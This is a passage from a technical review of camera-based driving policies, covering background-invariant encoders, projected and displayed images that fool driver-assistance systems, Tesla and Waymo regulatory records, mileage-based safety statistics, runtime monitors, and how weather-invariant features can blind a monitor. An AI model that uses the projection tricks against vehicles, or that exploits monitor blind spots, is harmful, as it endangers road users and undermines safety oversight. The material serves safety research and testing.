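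A third option is to build a simulator that closely resembles the place where the vehicle will drive. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, Amano and Azumi (2026) made a virtual copy of a university corridor and trained DreamerV3 to steer a powered wheelchair round a cardboard box using images of 64 by 64 pixels. During training, they varied the brightness, contrast and colour, and the positions of the wheelchair and the box. In the real corridor, the wheelchair drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and avoided the box in every trial. It turned at different points depending on whether the box was 2 or 3 metres away.

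DreamerV3 reconstructs its images, including the background, so this success did not depend on an invariant encoder. The walls were familiar and stationary, much like the indoor scenes where DreamerV3 had matched VIBES on robot-arm tasks. A car cannot rely on the same method because its developers would need a copy of every street in every season.

### Pictures of roads and flashing lights

The closest road equivalent of a video playing behind a walker is a screen or projector showing something a driver would react to. Security researchers at Ben-Gurion University have tested commercial driver-assistance systems with such images. They projected the figure of a person onto the road, and a car slowed down for it. They also inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen for a fraction of a second, and the system treated it as real. Projected lane markings could draw a car out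 of its lane.

A policy for the walker can learn to ignore everything on the screen, because nothing there affects its reward. On a road, a picture of a pedestrian and a real pedestrian can produce nearly identical pixels, but only the real one matters. A system needs other evidence to tell them apart. A flat picture has the wrong depth, its parts do not shift against one another as the car approaches, and it may appear somewhere a person could not stand. An encoder that learned to ignore pictures of people without using such cues could also learn to ignore real people.

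Braking for a projection may cause a rear-end collision, but failing to brake for a person is usually worse. The system should therefore slow down when the evidence is ambiguous, even though a test of background invariance would count that as a failure. A picture can also hide a danger. In the Fail2Drive tests, models drove into a wall printed with an image of an open road.

Flashing emergency lights are a different kind of distractor, because they are attached to something the car must avoid. In related tests, the confidence of camera-based vehicle detectors rose and fell as the lights flashed, and sometimes dropped enough for the detector to lose the vehicle. The effect was worst in the dark. A driving system should keep a steady estimate of the emergency vehicle's position through the flashes, but it should not discard the flashes, because they signal other drivers to give way. Tests on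 single corrupted images can miss this fault, since a detector may recognise the vehicle in one frame and lose it in the next.

These experiments tested commercial assistance systems and object detectors. They show that moving or displayed images can mislead camera-based systems on the road, but not whether the encoders from control-task research would be misled too.

### No full-size test of a background-invariant encoder

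Searches up to December 2026 found no published test of DBC, VIBES, CNSN or any other background-invariant encoder from the control-task literature on a full-size car. MaDi's physical test used a real robot arm, a real camera and a distracting video, but involved no driving.

The nearest test on a physical vehicle used small robots in Duckietown, a model town built for robotics research. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes XFD, a method that, like SRM, alters the spatial frequencies of training images to make a policy robust to changes in appearance. The policy trained entirely in simulation, then followed lanes and avoided obstacles on two physical tracks in ten evaluation runs. It outperformed its teacher policy both in simulation and on the tracks. The policy transferred despite differences between the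 simulator and the real tracks in appearance, camera response and motor behaviour, but a model town has no weather, and collisions there do little damage.

The Passat experiment is a practical template for the missing test. Researchers could train two driving networks on the same recordings, one with a background-invariant encoder and the other with ordinary augmentation, and drive both along the same street in mud, rain and glare. The networks should control speed as well as steering, so that slowing down when the view is poor can count as a success.

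## Records of deployed driverless and driver-assistance systems

The Passat experiment covered one street at 20 km/h. Commercial systems drive millions of miles on public roads, and US companies must report certain crashes and safety defects to the regulator. These reports are the best evidence of real harm. They are less useful for judging an encoder, because the regulator collects them to decide whether a vehicle has a defect, not to compare ways of training a network.

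### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must supervise it and take over when necessary. By March 2026, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before a possible recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more crashes that may be related.

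FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when camera images were too poor and warn the driver. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about two versions of this software, and its questions suggest how they work. A classifier estimates whether visibility is degraded and triggers an alert if its confidence passes a cutoff. FSD then either stays engaged or hands control to the driver. NHTSA asks how long each step takes, starting from when the fog or glare comes into view.

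The timing of the alert matters because the driver is the fallback. At 90 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes fully on a dry road needs about 83 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver needs the alert at least 3.3 seconds before they would reach it at that speed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

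Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the updated version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions.

Making such a detector more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms when the view is good. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether those changes led to more missed cases. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

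An encoder trained to give the same output with and without fog would remove the difference such a warning depends on. Developers could avoid this by running the visibility detector on the original image rather than on the output of the policy's encoder.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a camera technique called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results. Using rawer sensor readings could preserve contrast that ordinary image processing loses, but it could not recover the outline of a car if almost no light from that car reached the lens through the fog.

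The investigation will reveal less about night driving and ordinary rain, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights and wipers can deal with some darkness and rain. Yet night was when the camera network in *FALCON* lost nearly half its score.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in July 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for completing eight of the answers to 23 September. One of the eight questions concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, though the title alone is weak evidence. News searches up to early December found neither a recall nor a decision to close the case.

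The agency also asked whether 15 public statements about FSD were accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was replying to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have less reason to watch the road in the conditions under investigation.

Some Teslas have no driver to warn. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. If a Cybercab's cameras fail in fog, the car has to slow down or stop without help from anyone inside. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified the vehicle, but does not concern its perception.

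### Waymo's cars in floods and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but drove on. Waymo recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the recall to severe weather in San Antonio.

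The system's representation of the scene included the flood, but the system then made the wrong decision. A better estimate of the water's depth might have led it to stop the car. A policy trained to ignore wet weather might not even have slowed down.

Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and speeds in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps now exclude conditions in which the cars are more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. These restrictions make such encounters less likely but don't change how the software responds to deep water. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

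The report gives no rainfall or water depth at which the restrictions apply. Waymo's recall reports on floods, construction zones and school buses also give no limits for fog or snow. An outsider therefore cannot tell from these documents how bad the weather must be before a car stops taking passengers, which makes it hard to compare the company's limits with the conditions in a corruption benchmark.

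Construction zones present driverless cars with unusual scenery. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones on six occasions. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with closures. Despite these measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

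Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open how much of the problem was visual. An encoder that discarded cones as roadside clutter would cause the second fault but not the first. The remedy addresses both and also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This helps even when recognition is poor, because the car no longer needs a confident detection before it slows down.

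### A software fix for school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The software could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way. The report does not link the fault to weather, image quality or background.

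In this case, the cause seemed clear and the repair was quick. Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October, validated it, and had installed it in all affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. In December, the company formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the Austin school district had confirmed 24 violations, the latest on 12 January 2026. Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining the January incident and similar ones in Austin.

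In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether Waymo's software fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of these incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

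The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Installation ended eight weeks after the first known event, and the new query came almost a year after that. If 40% of the incidents fell in the first period and 60% in the second, the number per week would have dropped by about three-quarters. The true change could be larger or smaller, since the fleet's mileage varies, schools close in summer, and NHTSA may have counted over a shorter period. Outsiders cannot calculate the change without the number and dates of the incidents.

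Even after a large drop, the problem that the company had reported as remedied would remain. The fix may not have fully removed the original cause, or a different fault may have produced the same behaviour. Reuters reports that the query will examine the causes of the later incidents.

Waymo does not describe the tests behind its "successful validation". If they mostly replayed known incidents, they could show only that the new software handled those incidents. A more demanding test would vary the position of the bus, the number of lanes, the surrounding traffic and the length of the wait. Waymo would also have to repeat it after later releases, because the original fault came from a change to how the software predicted other road users, not to its rules for buses. A retrained encoder would need the same tests again.

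### Disclosures about sensors and training

Newsday reports that Tesla relies solely on cameras, while other companies add radar or lidar. These sensors fail under different conditions than cameras do. Radar works through most fog. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, though dense fog scatters its beam. With either sensor, a car may keep track of a vehicle that glare has hidden from the camera. The car still needs a camera to detect the colour of a traffic light. Extra sensors also do not correct a bad decision, and Waymo stated that its cars' sensors remained fully functional while the cars drove past school buses.

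The public documents do not establish that the missing radar caused the Tesla crashes. A comparison of Tesla's system in poor visibility before and after the company dropped radar would be better evidence. NHTSA has asked for any such validation work, and for the distances at which each of the system's sensors detects objects in fog, smoke and glare.

Neither these NHTSA documents on FSD nor Waymo's recall reports mention reinforcement learning. They describe functions such as detection, prediction and the ranking of hazards, but not how the companies trained them. Waymo's researchers have published experiments that combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but these don't establish which software the fleet uses. The crashes and recalls are therefore not evidence for or against policies trained by reinforcement learning, nor do the companies' safety records show that background-invariant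 encoders work.

### Crash rates and weather

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". Waymo can base this comparison on far more real-world driving than any other source of evidence in this field. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week.

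The quoted figure does not separate results by weather. An operator that suspends service in storms collects most of its miles in easier conditions, while the human average includes driving in storms. The following invented numbers show how much this could affect the comparison.

| | Good weather | Bad weather | Overall crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90% of miles, 1 crash per million | 10% of miles, 3 crashes per million | 1.2 |
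| Driverless fleet | 99% of miles, no crashes | 1% of miles, 10 crashes per million | 0.1 |

If human drivers never drove in bad weather, their crash rate would fall from 1.2 to 1, a reduction of only 17%. Avoiding bad weather is therefore unlikely to account for a twelvefold advantage, even if the real figures differ a good deal from these. But the driverless fleet in the table has that advantage overall and still crashes more than three times as often as human drivers when the weather is bad. An average crash rate can therefore be excellent evidence about the safety of the service as a whole but almost no evidence about its safety in fog.

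Tesla's comparisons are harder to interpret. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports the company's claim and the demand for evidence. Because a person supervises FSD, its crash rate measures the person and the software together. Drivers also choose when to use it and may switch it off in fog, which would count the hardest miles as manual driving.

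The crash count may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate FSD's crash rate per mile driven in fog.

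### Finding out which component failed

Public crash reports often leave out details that engineers need. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in redacted federal records. (Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system.) In another redacted case, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that driver assistance was on. This narrows down what was controlling the car, but does not show whether the error lay in the camera image, road detection, the planned path or the driver's supervision.

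NHTSA can demand more than it publishes, including video from the cars. For the FSD crashes in fog and glare, that video could help show whether the network missed a vehicle that was visible in the image, which is the question that matters most for encoder research. People could mark the first frame in which they can make out the vehicle ahead, and engineers could compare it with the moment when FSD detected that vehicle. If people can see the vehicle four seconds before impact but FSD detected it only one second before, the network failed to use information that was in the image for three seconds. Engineers could then run a more robustly trained encoder on the same frames to see whether it detects the vehicle sooner. If people cannot find the vehicle either, a better encoder is unlikely to help, and the car needed another sensor or a lower speed.

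## How much testing is enough, and what a runtime monitor can add

Crash videos can show why a car failed in fog, but deciding whether to put cars on the road also requires knowing how often they will fail. Deaths are so rare per mile that test driving can hardly measure their rate, and measuring it for one kind of weather is even harder. Developers therefore count more common events, test selected situations and run simulations. They can also add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during the drive whether the car is still in conditions it can handle. Such a monitor is harder to build if the car's encoder ignores the weather.

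### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nF). After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on F is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−nF) = 0.05, so F = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which corresponds to required distances of between 273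 and 214 million miles.

Even a good car can fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the benchmark has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death, and one ten times safer has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value, rather than only bounding it, needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

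If dense fog makes up 1% of driving, a fleet must drive 30 billion miles in total to collect 300 million miles in fog. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 170 million miles in the year to June 2026, and at that pace it would take about 175 years. People probably crash more often in fog too, so a fair benchmark would be less strict. If the human death rate in fog were three times the average, 10 billion miles would be enough, but that would still take the fleet about 60 years.

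The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) states that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a new screen for passengers does not affect braking. But a developer who retrains the encoder has no statistical reason to count the miles driven with the old one.

### Counting commoner events

Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's injury rate is no higher. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company considers this too few to test for a difference in fatal crashes, but it is more than enough for injuries.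 Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than those drivers.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, used another proxy: crashes that a person would have had to report to the police. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they read crash reports and judged which crashes met that standard, counting every crash in which an airbag deployed. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

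A proxy is useful only to the extent that it predicts deaths, and it may predict them differently for a machine than for human drivers. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark. Different kinds of crash kill at different rates, so an 82% drop in injury crashes doesn't imply an 82% drop in deaths, and the drop in deaths could be larger.

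These figures also leave the effect of weather mostly unexamined. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither the Waymo nor the human data covers snow, and the published human mileage is an annual average that can't be split by time of day. Injury crashes are common enough, though, that they could be used to assess driving in fog. If 1% of Waymo's miles were foggy, that would be 2.7 million miles, in which human drivers would have about ten injury crashes at their average rate. If Waymo had none, we could infer that its rate in fog was below about 1.1 per million miles. Comparing the two in fog would require Waymo to publish its mileage and crashes by visibility, and someone to estimate how far people drive in fog.

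### Using evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis combines the test miles with what engineers already had reason to believe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a conservative version, which assumes no more about the system than the stated prior beliefs support. In an example with no deaths, this version needs 69 million miles to reach high confidence, while Kalra and Paddock's method needs 275 million. It needs fewer miles because it uses prior beliefs, which somebody has to justify. When the example includes 43 deaths, the conservative version needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

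Young (2020), who works for a driving-safety consultancy, disagrees in *Automated Driving System Safety* that the mileage is prohibitive. He finds that a few million miles are typically enough to validate safety against a fatal-crash criterion, though Sweden, where such crashes are rare, would need 1.9 billion. But 3 million miles without a death only put an upper bound of one death per million miles on the rate, which is about a hundred times the US human rate. Any claim that the car is safer than that bound needs evidence besides the absence of deaths.

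### Simulation and rare-event sampling

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a target of one fatal error per billion hours, which is a thousand times better than its figure for human drivers. It describes a proposal to drive tens of billions of miles in a simulator instead.

Most of those simulated miles would be uneventful, and rare-event sampling skips them. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in a million miles, and the policy hits the pedestrian in one case in a hundred. Ordinary simulation produces one such collision per 100 million miles. A tester who simulates only step-outs gets about 100 collisions from 10,000 short runs, enough to estimate the 1% within about 20%. Multiplying by the frequency of step-outs gives the rate per mile:

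0.01 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 per 100 million miles

More generally, the tester draws situations x from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, and weights each crash by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of that situation on real roads. This weighting is mathematically correct, but p has to be estimated from recorded driving. If step-outs are three times as frequent in fog as the recordings suggest, the estimated rate is too low by a factor of three. A hazard that the tester never simulates adds nothing to the estimate, even if it often kills people on real roads.

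Developers also need evidence that the simulator is accurate, and some of it must come from real roads. CARLA's weather doesn't change tyre grip, so even a billion simulated miles in its rain would not show how a car skids on a wet road. Developers can compare the simulator with a test track in selected situations, for instance by checking whether a car that stops in 80 metres on a wet track also does so in the simulator. These comparisons are evidence of the simulator's accuracy only in similar situations. A retrained policy may get into different ones, and may also respond to a flaw in the rendered images that the old policy ignored.

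### Why a list of conditions cannot be complete

Scenario-based testing replaces random miles with a list of situations that the car must handle, and the list grows quickly as factors are added. Twelve factors, such as rain, fog, sun angle, road type and traffic, with five settings each, give 5¹² or about 244 million combinations. Testing each combination once for one minute would take 464 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers would need 17 days, but each combination would still have only one road layout, one pedestrian and one moment at which the pedestrian steps out.

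Testers can instead choose a set of tests that contains every pair of settings. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of settings, so there are 1,650 pairings to cover. One test covers 66 of them, and a carefully chosen set of a few dozen tests can cover them all. These tests find failures that need two conditions, such as low sun and a wet road, which together produce glare. They can miss a failure that also needs a bend and a cyclist.

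*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) adds that while the range of a single parameter may be obvious, the links between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when they depend on weather. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) similarly notes that some inputs combine features familiar from the training data in new ways, and that developers can only hope the network generalises to them. For example, a car's training data may include cyclists and snow but no cyclists in snow.

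### Paired tests for invariance and sensitivity

A paired test needs no complete list, because it checks how the policy responds to one change at a time. In the background test, the tester changes only something irrelevant, such as the posters on a wall, and requires the same action within a small tolerance. In the hazard test, the tester changes only something that matters, such as adding a child at the kerb, and requires a suitable change of action. With π(b, h) as the speed the policy requests for background b, and h equal to 1 if the hazard is present and 0 if not, the requirements are

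|π(b, h) − π(b′, h)| ≤ ε and π(b, 0) − π(b, 1) ≥ δ

where ε is the tolerance and δ the smallest acceptable slowdown.

A policy that always requests 40 km/h passes every background test perfectly because it does not use its camera images. A policy whose encoder discards a child along with the background posters also passes perfectly. The next table gives invented speeds, in km/h, for four policies on a street with a plain or a busy wall behind the kerb.

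| Policy | Plain wall, no child | Plain wall, child | Busy wall, no child | Busy wall, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the camera | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Slows for busy walls | 40 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Misses a child against a busy wall | 40 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct | 40 | 15 | 40 | 15 |

A policy may detect a child in front of a plain wall but miss one in front of a busy wall. It would pass a test that changes the wall only when the street is empty and adds a child only in front of the plain wall. The dangerous error appears only when the background and the hazard change together, so the test needs all four combinations of plain or busy wall, with or without a child.

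Weather often belongs in neither test. For fog, the tester can require a safe speed instead. With the earlier friction values, a car that responds in half a second and can see 50 metres ahead can drive at up to 83 km/h on a dry road, or 65 km/h on a wet one, and still stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. A policy that drives at 100 km/h in that fog fails, even if it steers perfectly.

The rule of three applies to pairs as well as miles. After 300 randomly drawn pairs without a failure, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. After 30,000 without a failure, it is below one in 10,000. A simulator can run that many, but the bound covers only the kinds of pairs the tester samples.

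Simulators can change one object and leave every other pixel alone, which is harder with recorded images. In Aher's DRIVE-C collection, each corrupted clip lines up pixel by pixel with its clean original, which suits tests of mild corruptions that should not alter the plan. DRIVE-C has no matching clips with and without a hazard. Image-editing software could add a hazard, but people would need to check that it had not also altered a shadow or a road marking that the policy uses. Single images also test only the first response. In a closed-loop test, the tester should compare outcomes such as how close the car comes to the child. Passing on recordings would not be enough either, because recorded results predicted the Passat's drives poorly.

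### What a runtime monitor checks

No test covers everything, so a monitor has to recognise conditions that the tests missed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ODD from the part of it that the model has learned adequately. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. A monitor that only checks the car's location and the weather against the ODD would miss the rare sign. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that limits on speed, position or weather don't always match the limits of the training data.

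Detectors of unfamiliar input look for images unlike those in the training set. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features z and the average μ of the training features:

D(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how much each training feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of each feature's squared distance from its average, measured in standard deviations. A feature three standard deviations away adds 9, and one that is half a standard deviation away adds 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a cutoff.

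The cutoff has to be strict because a camera takes about 30 images a second. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images does so about 18 times a minute. Requiring several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays correct ones.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence of change over time. A martingale is a running score that tends neither to rise nor to fall while the inputs follow their usual pattern. If it starts at 1 and cannot become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%. The monitor runs two such scores, one sensitive to sensor degradation and the other to a new environment, and raises an alert when either reaches 100. In a flight simulator, it identified the right kind of change and gave no false alerts. The two kinds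 of change call for different responses. For example, cleaning the lens would help with a dirty camera but not with an unfamiliar town. The guarantee would be harder to keep on a road, where successive images are strongly related and the light changes constantly in normal driving.

Other monitors estimate camera health. Aher's baseline network predicts a score between 0 and 1 from the images. The score tracked the severity of underexposure and motion blur fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.73, but it barely tracked defocus (0.12) and tended to move the wrong way for sensor noise (−0.16). Clean clips averaged 0.38 and corrupted ones 0.28. Because these averages are so close, a cutoff that caught most of the corrupted clips would probably also reject many clean ones.

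Some researchers want monitors that people can read. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns rules, in ordinary terms, for when an object detector is reliable. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses large image-and-text models, not trained for the task, to describe a driving scene in the categories of ISO 34503, an international standard for specifying ODDs. An engineer can compare "heavy rain, unlit road" with the ODD more easily than they can compare a distance of 14.2. But the model that writes the description can also be wrong. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes learned detectors from its method because each would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD.

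### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond by doing something safer. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research that links ODD monitoring to a reduced form of driving and to minimum-risk manoeuvres such as a controlled stop. It cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog, for example, may cause a crash.

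One design hands control to a simpler program that only stays in lane, slows down and stops. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a large network, and may be able to prove some of its properties. The program should not depend on the same camera as the network, or one patch of glare could disable both. The switch also has to happen early enough. At 90 km/h, full braking takes 45 metres even on a dry road, so an alarm that comes when visibility has already fallen to 40 metres is too late to avoid hitting a stopped car that has just come into view.

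### Why invariant features can blind the monitor

A monitor can fail completely to detect a change in weather if, for convenience, it reads only the features that the policy already computes and the encoder is weather-invariant. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) defines a representation Z as invariant if its distribution is the same in every environment. If Z has the same distribution in fog as in clear weather, any rule that reads only Z raises an alarm equally often in both. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate in clear weather therefore flags only 1% of foggy images.

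Real encoders are only partly invariant, and the argument extends to them. For a single image,

|P(alarm in fog) − P(alarm in clear weather)| ≤ TV

where TV, a number between 0 and 1, is the total variation distance between the features in the two conditions. With TV = 0.1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags at most 11% of foggy images. It might still detect a long fog bank by combining many images, provided that some difference remains in each. The better the invariance training works, the less there is to combine.

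This part of the case rests on reasoning, because no published study appears to have trained a driving policy to ignore weather and then measured whether a monitor reading the policy's features can still detect the weather. Related work on image classifiers is consistent with that reasoning. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows how an unconstrained network can give familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features, so that a model built on those features is confident about both.

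In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) measured a milder effect on images of 32 by 32 pixels. CenterLoss, a loss that pulls images of the same class together, improved classification but made unfamiliar images harder to detect. The probability that the detector rated an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one fell from 0.948 to 0.937, so the share of such pairs ranked in the wrong order rose by about a fifth. CenterLoss compresses differences within a class, not differences in weather, so the size of the effect on a driving encoder could differ considerably. Ray also trained part of the detector on images from one of the collections used to test it, which makes both scores higher than they would be on truly new images.

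*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a remedy for feature collapse that exposes the conflict. It encourages the encoder f to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

K_L·d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U·d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit K_L keeps the features of different images apart, but background invariance requires two views of a street that differ only in their clouds to have the same features. No encoder can satisfy both exactly when K_L is above zero.

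The monitor could use an earlier layer instead. Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, found that signs of altered brightness, contrast and hue are present in the early layers of image networks and fade in deeper ones. *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness* (2020) likewise found that early layers respond most to image corruption. However, augmentation weakens this option. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) found that training with an alteration made a network more invariant to it in all but the first one or two layers.

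In the safer design, the monitor reads the raw image or a separate sensor, such as a rain sensor, radar or lidar. With CNSN, it could also read the mean and standard deviation of each feature map before the normalization steps change them.

A monitor that reads the raw image may flag an unusual cloud as unfamiliar, which brings back the sensitivity to background that invariance was meant to remove. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such changes. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* counts an alarm caused by a new environment as an error. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that changed conditions can make a network unreliable and that detectors should catch them. A car needs a policy that ignores unusual clouds and a monitor that reports fog, which probably requires separate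 networks trained on different signals.

A direct experiment would take few resources. Researchers could train one policy with and without a weather-invariant encoder, then give the same type of detector either the features or the raw image. They should report the share of foggy drives detected in time for the car to slow down, with every detector set to the same false-alarm rate in clear weather.

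### Perception contracts

A perception contract connects errors in perception to the safety of the whole car. It specifies, for each true state x, a set M(x) of outputs that the perception module may produce. If the car ahead is 30 metres away, for example, the contract might allow estimates from 24 to 36 metres. The contract has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the module's output really lies in M(x).
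- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the car in a set R of safe states from which it can remain safe.

Researchers first used such contracts for keeping a car in a straight lane, a system with three state variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends them to an aircraft landing, with six variables, and a drone flying through gates, with twelve. The analysis also finds conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun.

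The true state is unknown during a drive, so the car cannot look up M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, work backwards from the output y to all the states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

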